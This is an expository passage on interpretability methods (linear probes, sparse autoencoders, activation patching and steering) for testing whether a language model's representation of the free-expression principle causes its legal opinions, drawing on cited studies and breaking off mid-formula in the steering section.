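# Testing whether a language model's internal representation of a legal principle causes its legal reasoning

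## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and uses the last of these to pick the next piece of text. Interpretability researchers study the numbers computed between the prompt and the output. They can often tell from these numbers what a text is about, including fairly abstract properties such as whether a statement is true. It is a separate and harder question whether the model uses such a property to produce its output, for example whether it uses a legal principle when it writes a judicial opinion.

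Suppose a city dismisses a water department clerk for writing online that the mayor botched the response to a flood. A researcher gives a language model the facts and asks for an opinion. The model writes that the dismissal violated freedom of expression because the city punished the clerk for speaking on a matter of public concern. The researcher also records the model's internal numbers on many cases and trains a simple classifier on them to distinguish free-expression cases from others, which it does almost without error. The model therefore has an internal pattern that correlates with the principle. Such a pattern is usually called a representation, whether or not the model uses it. The question is whether this representation produced the opinion or only accompanied it.

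The representation may have produced the opinion, but the same observations could arise in other ways, which recording more cases does not rule out. Opinions about public employees who criticise mayors tend to contain certain phrases, and a model trained on many of them could get from "dismissed", "mayor" and "wrote online" to those phrases without using the representation. Or an earlier signal, such as one for a quarrel between a citizen and an official, could affect both the representation and the opinion, so that they vary together although neither affects the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about refusals of harmful requests. Internal numbers may accurately predict whether a model will refuse because earlier layers encode some other concept that affects both the numbers and the refusal.

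Reading the opinion more closely doesn't settle the question either. The opinion contains the model's expressed reasoning, meaning the reasons and conclusion it writes, and the model can cite free expression as its ground no matter what computation produced the text.

### Why free expression is a hard case

A list of words can't identify which disputes the principle of free expression governs. Suppose a bus driver goes to a council meeting on her day off and stands with her back to the mayor while he talks, and the town fires her the next morning. A description of these facts need not contain "speech", "expression" or "opinion", yet the principle governs the dispute because the town punished her for what the gesture conveyed. The principle doesn't govern a publisher's lawsuit against a printer for delivering an anthology of speeches on free speech three weeks late, even though the text of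 the case is full of such words, because the dispute is about late delivery.

Free expression is an abstract concept in this sense. An internal signal that responded only to speech vocabulary would do well on most ordinary cases, since the vocabulary and the principle usually occur together, but it would fail on the bus driver and the printer. A principle can also be relevant to a case without deciding it. A man who posts a threat to burn down his neighbour's house may plead free expression and lose. "Speech words occur", "free expression bears on this" and "the speaker should win" are therefore different properties, and a researcher who wants to study the second needs cases in which it varies independently of the other two. In a parallel example from Joshi and colleagues, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the quantities that a method recovers will not reflect either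 of them separately.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then processes the tokens through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called that token's activation at that layer. It does this in two steps. Attention lets a token's activation take in information from the activations of earlier tokens, but not later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's activation separately. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's activation to produce the next token of the answer. It adds that token to the text and repeats the whole process for each new token.

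When a prompt gives a text first and a question about it afterwards, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). In the clerk's case, the positions to examine are therefore the instruction to write an opinion and the part of the opinion written so far.

Layers do not overwrite one another's work. Each adds its result to the running total. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and editing model components, write the update at layer $l$ as

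$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + h_{\text{attn}}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h_{\text{ffn}}(x^{l,\text{mid}}),$$

where $x^l$ is a token's activation as it enters the layer, $h_{\text{attn}}$ is the output of attention and $h_{\text{ffn}}$ the output of the feed-forward network. (The equations leave out a rescaling step.) The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers and the token's embedding, which is the list of numbers that the model looks up for the token at the start. The residual stream does no processing itself. It works as a channel between layers, and what one layer writes there stays available to all later ones unless some layer cancels it. That makes it the natural place to look for a representation of a legal principle,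 and the natural place to tamper with one.

### Directions and features

An activation in the residual stream has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A single entry need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues note that the model would behave the same if one rotated the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. So researchers look for a direction instead, which is a vector $v$ in activation space. They use how far an activation $x$ extends along $v$, given by $v \cdot x / \lVert v \rVert$, as a measure of a concept. For example, the clerk's case might score 4 along a good free-expression direction, while a quarrel about a garden fence might score 0.5.

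This practice is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions and the intensity of a concept as the distance along its direction. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish a weak version, that models encode some concepts this way, from a strong version, that they encode all concepts this way. They report considerable evidence for the weak version and cite work showing that the strong version is false for some models. Researchers therefore have to test whether legal principles are encoded this way for each principle and each model.

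One way to get a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a labelled concept from activations and leaves the model unchanged. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies directions without labels. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger model. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $a$, few of which are active at once, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up learned directions, each multiplied by its number in $a$. Every one of these learned directions is an SAE feature. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues,

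$$a = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$. The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are what the SAE learns, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The squared term punishes poor reconstruction, the term with $\lambda$ punishes spreading the activation over many features, and the rows of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features. The motive for having so many is the hypothesis that a model can store more concepts than an activation has entries, provided that each concept is active only rarely.

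A feature has no label at first, so somebody, often another language model, reads the texts on which it is active and writes one. A good label predicts where the feature will be active on new text, but Joshi and colleagues stress that this does not confirm the feature's causal role. An SAE may also have no feature for the concept being studied. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text in chat format had them. For a similar reason, a search could fail to find a free-expression feature even if the model represents the principle.

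### Base and instruction-tuned models

A base model is trained only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been further trained to follow requests, typically on example dialogues and then on human or AI preferences between answers. This further training can make the model's answers depend more or less on a representation while leaving the representation itself largely in place.

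Laubrock compared six base models with their further-trained versions on two main tasks. The first was to judge whether statements, with and without negation, were true. Probes recovered the right answer perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly, and further training corrected their answers. The second task was to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Probes again separated the two groups well, but the models' own answers did not, and the models often rated the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. On this task, further training made the answers less sensitive on average. Someone seeking a legal opinion would ask an instruction-tuned model, and results like these are a reason not to assume that a finding about its base model still holds for it.

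### What an intervention is

To intervene on a model is to set some internal quantity to a chosen value and let the rest of the computation run. Let $F$ be a number read off the output, for instance how strongly the model prefers "unlawful" to "lawful" as the next word. Let $o$ be an internal object such as an activation, and $\tilde{o}$ the value that the experimenter puts in its place. Zhang and colleagues define the causal effect of $o$ as

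$$\Delta F(o) = F(\text{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o).$$

The "do" comes from the mathematics of causal inference and means that the experimenter set the value rather than waiting for inputs where it happens to occur.

Editing the representation can test causation where the classifier could not. If the quarrel signal feeds both the free-expression representation and the opinion, all three vary together in recorded runs. The experimenter therefore reruns the clerk's case with the prompt and quarrel signal unchanged, but gives the representation the value it has in the fence dispute. The opinion will stay the same if the representation is only a by-product. If the opinion changes, the edit caused the change, because nothing else differs between the two runs.

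As Laubrock notes, a language model is a computer program whose every state an experimenter can record, replace and restore. The experimenter can therefore change one state while holding everything else fixed. Researchers who study human decisions, such as a judge's, cannot do this, so they have to randomise or adjust statistically. Sampling the next token introduces some randomness, but the experimenter can remove it by always choosing the most likely token.

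Researchers can have full control over an edit and still not know what information it changed, because an activation carries many pieces of information at once. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Its activations reflect that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Setting an activation to zero disturbs whichever of these it holds. Replacing it with the corresponding activation from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of sentence the same.

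A legal version of that pair would compare the clerk who criticised the mayor with one whom the same city dismissed for missing shifts, in otherwise identical wording. Without any edits, the model should write different opinions in the two cases. This difference in behaviour between matched inputs is the natural contrast, which a representation of free expression is supposed to explain.

### Four claims about a representation

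Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, distinguish four claims that researchers make about an internal feature and often confuse with one another. From weakest to strongest, the claims are association, control, sufficiency and use.

A feature is associated with a concept if its value tracks the concept, including on inputs that were not used to find the feature. For example, a direction is associated with the principle of free expression if activations extend further along it on free-expression cases than on others. Probes and the labels on SAE features provide evidence of association. Sharkey and colleagues suggest using probes only to generate hypotheses about which components matter, and using other methods to confirm them.

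Control means that editing the feature changes the model's behaviour. The usual test is steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. If steering along the free-expression direction makes the model decide fence disputes on grounds of free expression, then the direction gives control, even if the resulting opinions are poor.

Being able to predict a model's behavior from its activations doesn't guarantee being able to control that behavior by editing them. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a nonlinear readout from activations late in a model's reasoning predicted how concentrated the model was on one next action, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on held-out data. The experimenters then added a direction associated with a particular action to the activations at the same site. This changed the action to the intended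 one in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. The paper warns against concluding that the representation is causally irrelevant, which seems right to me. The steering edit moved the activations along one straight line, so it may have missed what the nonlinear readout picked up.

Control, in turn, does not establish the claims that matter most here. A feature's natural range is the set of values it takes on ordinary, unedited inputs, and steering can push the feature far outside that range. Che and Li point out that a large enough push may work through parts of the model that ordinary inputs never engage. The remaining claims therefore concern values that the model itself produces.

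Sufficiency is how much of the natural contrast appears when the experimenter copies in only the feature's value. In the case of the clerk who missed shifts, the experimenter gives the feature the value it had in the case of the clerk who criticised the mayor, then measures how far the opinion moves towards free expression. Use is how much the model's ordinary behaviour depends on the feature. In the basic test, the experimenter copies the value from the missed-shifts case into the critic's case and measures how much of the contrast disappears.

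In practice, one of these claims can hold without the others. Che and Li re-examined an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, that earlier researchers had linked to names the model cannot answer questions about. The feature separated unknown from known names moderately well, scoring 0.745 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering with it raised the share of questions about unknown names that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Yet copying in the feature's natural value transferred only 0.12 of the natural contrast, and removing the feature eliminated only 0.07. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. A free-expression feature could likewise have a fitting label and a strong steering effect, yet play no detectable part in the model's ordinary legal reasoning.

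The idea that use matters comes partly from philosophy. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed criteria for saying that a model represents a property. One is that the model uses the information its activations carry about the property to perform its task. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) matches the criteria to experiments. A successful probe is evidence that the information is there, and if performance drops after an edit reduces that information, this is evidence that the model uses it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that building the task into the definition makes claims about representation much less general. The objection is fair for a definition of representation, but the restriction is useful for studying legal reasoning, because a model might use a free-expression representation to name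 a case's area of law and not use it when writing the opinion.

Joshi and colleagues place questions about one particular opinion on the top rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals about a single instance. Most experiments report averages over many prompts. Rerunning the clerk's case with an edit shows how that edit affects that opinion, but not how it would affect other cases.

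### Why sufficiency and use need separate tests

A feature can suffice for a behaviour even if the behaviour does not depend on it. In a small example adapted from one by Heimersheim and Nanda, a model has two internal signals, *a* and *b*. Both are 1 on a speech case and 0 on a matched case. The output is 1 if the opinion rests on free expression and 0 if it does not. The model might combine the signals by "or", so that either is enough, or by "and", so that both are required.

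| Run | *a* | *b* | Output if "*a* or *b*" | Output if "*a* and *b*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech case, unedited | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Matched case, unedited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matched case, *a* copied in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Speech case, *a* removed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without edits, the "or" model and the "and" model behave identically, and *a* would be equally informative to a probe in both. In the "or" model, copying in *a* alone reproduces the whole contrast, while removing *a* alone changes nothing because *b* is enough to produce the behaviour. In the "and" model, copying in *a* alone has no effect because *b* is missing, while removing *a* eliminates the behaviour.

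Both arrangements are plausible for law. Under "or", a model might register at two places in the prompt that the city punished the clerk for his post, and either record might be enough for the opinion to discuss free expression. Under "and", one signal might mark that the clerk's conduct conveyed a message and another that the city acted because of the message, with the opinion discussing free expression only when both are present. If the arrangement is "or", removing *a* alone would suggest that the model does not use it, even though removing *a* and *b* together would take the output to 0.

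This redundancy occurs in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which normally do little on a task but compensate when an experimenter disables the component that usually performs it. In one study they cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so measuring only the net change would capture about 30% of the original component's contribution.

Che and Li found both asymmetries when they tested directions that track whether a model knows a name, instead of single SAE features. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, copying in the direction's value transferred 0.89 of the natural contrast, and removing it eliminated 0.07. In Gemma 2 2B, copying transferred 0.27 and removal eliminated 0.61. A researcher who ran only the copying test on Llama would have concluded that the direction accounts for nearly all of the behaviour, and one who ran only the removal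 test would have concluded that it hardly matters. The results fit "or" in Llama and "and" in Gemma, but they do not prove either structure, because Che and Li edited a single token at a single layer and the computation may involve many tokens and layers.

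## Reading legal concepts from a model's activations

Researchers usually look for a legal concept in a model's activations by training a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight and adds the results to get a score for the concept. A successful probe is evidence of association, the weakest of the four claims, but the later tests depend on it. For example, an experimenter who steers along a direction that tracks speech vocabulary will learn how that vocabulary affects the output, but little about the principle of free expression.

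### How a linear probe works

The researcher first labels a set of texts, for example 1 if free expression governs the dispute and −1 if it doesn't. She then runs the model on each text and records its activations at a chosen layer. Each token has its own activation, so she has to choose one or combine them. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models register what kind of outside help a request calls for, such as a search or a booking. It used the activation at the last token of the prompt, which can contain information from all the earlier tokens. Other researchers average over tokens. The choice matters when the prompt ends in a question. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) probes for privacy norms at the last token of a template that calls for a judgement, where a probe could pick up the answer the model is about to give instead of the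 norm behind it.

Next she fits the weights. For a yes-or-no label the standard method is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability:

$$P(y=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ an offset. In the notation of Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

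over $n$ labelled texts. If a free-expression case gets a score of 2, its probability is 0.88 and it adds only 0.13 to the sum. If a fence dispute gets the same score, it adds 2.13. The second term is a penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavy it is. The researcher tries several values of $\lambda$ and keeps the one that predicts best on texts outside the fitting set.

Some labels are matters of degree. A lawyer might rate from 0 to 1 how far an opinion rests on free expression. Ridge regression fits the score directly to such a rating, with the same kind of penalty:

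$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-w\cdot x_i-b)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

With either method $w$ is the probe's direction. (Researchers usually rescale the entries of the activations to a common spread before fitting, and have to undo this to get a direction in the model's own units.)

The last step is to score the probe on held-out texts, which were not used to fit it. For yes-or-no labels, the usual score is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen free-expression case gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen other case. With three cases of each kind there are nine pairs, and a probe that orders eight of them correctly has an AUC of 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off between yes and no, so a probe for a rare concept can have a very high AUC and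 still raise many false alarms at any practical cut-off.

For ratings the usual score is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar{y})^2},$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average rating. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average every time, and held-out predictions can be worse than that, which makes $R^2$ negative. When there are too few cases for a separate test set, researchers use cross-validation. They divide the cases into, say, five groups, train on four, predict the fifth, and rotate until every case has a prediction from a probe that was not trained on it.

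### Twenty-six trade-secret factors

In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) applied this method to American trade-secret law. Researchers in AI and law have long described such disputes by their factors, which are stereotypical patterns of fact that favour one side. A catalogue called CATO lists 26 factors, such as that the plaintiff took no security measures, or that a competitor could have learned the information by reverse engineering. As with free expression, very different facts can satisfy the same factor.

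Real cases usually contain several factors, so Zhang and Ashley had a language model write passages of two to four sentences, each built around a single factor, in varied industries and narrative styles. A second model labelled every passage against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. When humans checked 220 passages with the labels hidden, they agreed on 217. The corpus has 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without any, split about evenly between training and testing. Passages generated together were all put in the same half.

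Zhang and Ashley used the base versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 8B and of Gemma 2 2B. They averaged each passage's activations over its tokens at three layers of each model. For each factor, they trained a logistic probe to distinguish passages that express it from passages that express other factors or none. At the best of the three layers, the held-out AUC was between 0.998 and 1.000 for every factor in every model.

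They then tried the same with a few SAE features. On the training passages, they ranked the features by how well each one alone separated the two groups, then fitted new classifiers to the top one and the top five. A single feature at its best layer reached an AUC between 0.86 and 1.00, depending on the factor. At the middle layer, averaged over factors, one selected feature scored about 0.95 and five scored almost 0.99, whereas five random features scored between 0.53 and 0.58. Zhang and Ashley chose the best layer on the test passages, which inflates the best-layer scores slightly, since the next-best layer typically scored only 0.011 lower.

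A strong single-feature score doesn't mean that the feature corresponds to the legal factor. In the smaller Qwen model, the same feature best predicted both whether the information could be reverse-engineered and whether the defendant had reverse-engineered it. CATO treats these as two factors, but a feature that responded to any mention of reverse engineering would predict both well. Features for free expression raise the same problem. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, lists one whose automatic label describes phrases about freedom of speech and the First Amendment. Its entry for a constitutional-rights feature in Gemma 2 27B mentions terms such as "First Amendment" and "Supreme Court". If these features respond to such terms, they may not be active on the example of the bus driver who turned her back on the mayor.

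The main reason for caution is that a TF-IDF classifier, which Zhang and Ashley trained on the text alone and not the model's activations, also achieved a near-perfect AUC. This classifier represents each passage by how often each word and each pair of adjacent words occurs, giving less weight to those found in most passages. Zhang and Ashley conclude that factor information can be read from the activations, but that the result doesn't distinguish this information from the wording that expresses it.

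Their sample passages show why. Four of them describe a lack of security measures, and three of those contain the words "on a shared drive with no access controls", although the companies and industries differ. The training and test passages were generated the same way, so a classifier could do very well on the test just by picking up stock phrases. Both classifiers also scored close to the maximum, so the test could not show whether the activations have an advantage over the words.

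### Separating the concept from its wording

A word baseline such as TF-IDF is informative only if it leaves the probe room to do better. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of ten emotions, reports 54.6% accuracy for TF-IDF and 63.6% for the best probe, where guessing would give 10%. Word counts alone can therefore match 44.6 of the probe's 53.6 points above chance. The gap was larger in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), where word counts reached 73% and the probe 90% in telling how demanding a question is.

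How well word counts can detect a concept depends on the concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts detected toxic text and attempts to get around a model's safety training with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98, because both have a distinctive vocabulary. For positive and negative sentiment, word counts reached only 0.83, compared with 0.97 for activations, because the sentiment of a phrase like "not bad" depends on how its words combine. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) classified the steps in models' written reasoning. Activations did better than words overall, but not for the step of breaking a problem into parts, which tends to begin with stock phrases. Judicial writing is also full of stock phrases, so word counts will probably do well on typical free-expression cases.

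A probe that clearly beats a TF-IDF classifier may still be relying on wording. TF-IDF treats "dismissed" and "fired" as unrelated words, whereas a language model's embeddings of them are probably similar, so the probe might win just by generalising across synonyms. Choo and colleagues also tested probes on requests whose wording suggests the wrong label. One request says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many it lists. The title suggests that someone must look up live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. On ordinary requests, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 94.0% of the time, compared with 83% to 86% for text-only classifiers. On the misleading requests, the probes fell to 60.5% and the text-only classifiers to between 36% and 39%. The activations evidently contain something beyond the cues that the text-only classifiers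 used. But the probes also lost more than a third of their accuracy, and the misleading set contained only 220 requests, which language models had written and screened.

Being readable only in late layers doesn't show that a concept is abstract. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well a linear classifier can recover the input token from activations at each layer, and finds no steady progression from words to meaning. Wording may also continue to influence activations in layers where this classifier does worse.

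A better test uses contrastive passages, which change the legally relevant facts and keep the words. Consider these two statements:

- The city dismissed the clerk for his post about the mayor, not for his missed shifts.
- The city dismissed the clerk for his missed shifts, not for his post about the mayor.

Free expression governs the first dispute but, if the statement of facts is accurate, not the second. Both descriptions contain exactly the same words, so a classifier that uses only single-word counts must give them the same score. A classifier that also counts adjacent word pairs could still distinguish them by "mayor, not" and "shifts, not", so a researcher would need many sentence patterns. Zhang and Ashley propose passages of this kind for future work, including ones in which someone other than the plaintiff takes the security measures.

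The labels also have to separate the principle from other quantities that vary with it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses probes to test for a model's running estimate of the hidden state of a random process. For one of the processes, this estimate and the model's next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a linear probe cannot determine which of the two the activations encode. A legal dataset in which the speaker wins every free-expression case has much the same problem, because the principle and the outcome always coincide.

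### Few cases and thousands of dimensions

Legal datasets are often small. One experiment on constitutional principles had 49 Supreme Court cases, while an activation has thousands of entries and the probe has one weight for each. With so many weights, a probe can easily fit the training cases even if the activations don't encode the legal concept. A straight line can divide three points in a plane into any two groups, provided the points don't all lie on one line. The same holds in higher dimensions. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) notes that, for its model of randomly generated data, a linear classifier can almost surely fit any labels if there are at least as many dimensions as examples. With 50 cases and 2,048 entries, a probe could perfectly reproduce the results of 50 coin tosses, so its accuracy on the training cases is not evidence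 that it has found a legal concept.

The penalty limits this overfitting. Without it, once some $w$ separates the training cases, lengthening $w$ always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. Gao and colleagues point out that the penalty keeps the solution finite. Tuning the penalty can also make the direction more stable. When they repeatedly dropped a fifth of the training data and refitted, the directions from different runs had a typical cosine similarity of 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one, where 1 means the same direction. Stability matters for steering because an unstable direction partly reflects which cases happened to be in the sample. Another way to limit overfitting is to compress the activations before fitting. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reduces 2,048 entries to 16, and calculates the compression from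 the training cases alone so that no information from the held-out cases leaks in.

Leaks can also come from related cases. If a trial judgment is in the training set and the appeal is in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the dispute, so both judgments belong in the same set. Even without leaks, a held-out score is imprecise with so few cases. An accuracy of 80% on 50 independent cases has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

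A permutation test shows how high the procedure could score by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels among the cases, refits the probe, records its held-out score, and repeats this, say, 999 times. If 4 of the 999 shuffled runs score at least as well as the real one, the estimated probability of scoring that well by chance is $(4+1)/(999+1)=0.005$. She must repeat every step in each run, including the choice of layer. Otherwise the real score is inflated by a search over dozens of layers that was not repeated for the shuffled runs.

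A permutation test can rule out chance as the explanation for a probe's accuracy, but the probe may still be relying on wording, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to the words along with every other link. In the emotion study, the probe scored 10.6% with shuffled labels, which is practically chance, while a classifier using word counts scored 54.6% with the true labels.

### Control tasks

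A probe may also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word occurred. These labels are unrelated to English grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

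| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have got nearly the same result by memorising words, which is one argument for keeping probes linear. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

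For legal cases, a researcher could give each city in the corpus a random label and apply it to all of that city's disputes. If a probe can predict those labels on new disputes, it can recognise cities, and it might score well on free expression just because some cities are sued over speech more often. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a variation better suited to legal cases. Success rates differed by position in the chain of reasoning, so a probe for success could simply have detected an activation's position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes still beat it by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for another. The legal equivalent would shuffle labels only among public-employment cases, to check that a free-expression probe does more than detect public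 employers.

High selectivity does not establish that a representation encodes the property, although the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it that way. A probe trained on Zhang and Ashley's passages could be highly selective because it learned the stock phrases that recur with each factor, which would be easier to learn than random labels. Low selectivity is also ambiguous, because the control score depends on what the activations contain as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with one that had random weights.

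### Information the task does not need

Even if a probe passes all these checks, the model could still encode the property without needing it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training small neural networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They then probed the networks for tense on sentences where it varied. For one architecture, the probe reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same architecture trained on an equal amount of data with mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%.

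Much of this information came from the networks' initial word embeddings, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not tense had varied in training. They also built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings, in positions that did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* with accuracy well above chance, and its accuracy was higher for larger networks.

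These networks were tiny by current standards, and each learned a single task. A language model learns to continue text of every kind, so a legal principle, unlike the letter *c* in those networks, might always be of some use to it, such as for predicting the headings of a casebook. This makes the model more likely to represent the principle even when it writes an opinion that doesn't depend on it. Laubrock found that a model's answers can also lack information that a probe recovers. Choo and colleagues' probes recovered all three labels for 94.0% of requests. When asked directly for the labels, Llama 3.1 8B gave all three correctly for only 68.0%, though it was given just four labelled examples while the probes had 1,600.

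Even if a probe for free expression were tested on thousands of real cases, ranked contrastive passages perfectly, and passed every control, it would show only that the activations at, say, layer 20 distinguish the disputes that the principle governs from the rest. It would not show that the model uses this distinction to produce its opinion. Two models could be identical up to layer 20, with the later layers of one computing the opinion from the distinction and those of the other computing it from phrases that usually appear in cases about dismissed employees. The distinction would have no effect in the second model, but both models would have the same layer 20 activations on any given prompt, so every probe trained there would score the same on both. Even in the first model, the direction of the probe's weights may differ from the direction that changes the output. Zhang and Ashley ran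 no interventions, and they identify suppressing or amplifying a selected feature as the way to test whether a model's outputs depend on it.

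## Steering: adding a concept's direction

Steering is the most direct test of whether a direction gives control over the output. The experimenter shifts the model's activations along the direction and compares the resulting opinion with the one the model writes without steering.

### The edit

The experimenter replaces a token's activation $h$ at some layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert v,$$

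where $v$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $\alpha$ is the strength. If $h$ has length 50 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the push has length 10. The later layers work from $h'$ as they would from any other activation, and the model's weights stay the same.

The simplest way to get $v$ is a difference of means:

$$v \propto \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}h_i-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N}h_i.$$

Here $P$ is a set of texts that involve the concept, and $N$ is a set of texts that don't. The experimenter can also use the weights of a linear probe as the direction, or the row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ for an SAE feature. These choices are not interchangeable, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) concludes that a probe and a steering direction are different objects.

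A difference of means contains every systematic difference between the two sets. If most of the free-expression cases involve public employers and most of the others involve neighbours, $v$ will partly be a direction for public employment. Matched pairs of cases reduce this problem.

The choice of activations to average also matters. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), changing only those activations, while keeping the edit fixed, substantially changed how often steering succeeded in three instruction-tuned models. Strong directions came from the point where a model was about to produce or continue the target behaviour. This complicates legal work, because a direction taken just before the model writes a free-expression analysis may steer well, yet encode what the model is about to write and little of how it represented the facts.

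The experimenter also chooses the tokens at which to add the direction. Adding it only at the statement of facts tests whether changing how the model represents the dispute affects the opinion. Adding it at every token, including those the model generates, directly influences each word of the opinion, which could fill the opinion with speech vocabulary without changing anything resembling legal analysis.

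### How strong a push

A push of length 10 can be large in one model and negligible in another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured an average activation length of about 1,577 at the layer they steered in Qwen3 1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. The push is therefore 0.6% of the length of a typical activation in Qwen and 29% in Llama. Length also varies within a model. In Qwen, activations on generated text were about half as long as those on the prompt. The factor $\lVert h\rVert$ in the formula corrects for both differences.

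Relative size matters because the model rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it. Details aside, the rescaling divides the activation by its length, so the next layer works from

$$\frac{h'}{\lVert h'\rVert}=\frac{\hat h+\alpha v}{\lVert \hat h+\alpha v\rVert},\qquad \hat h=\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

The original length has dropped out. At $\alpha=0.1$ the result is nearly all $\hat h$, and at $\alpha=10$ it is nearly all $v$.

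Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what happens between these extremes in a simplified language model. For each possible next token $z$, they define $M(z)$ as the average log-probability of $z$ after texts in $P$ minus its average after texts in $N$. Their assumptions imply that adding $\alpha$ times the raw difference of means (so $\alpha$ is not a fraction of the activation's length here) changes the probability of $z$ from $p(z)$ to

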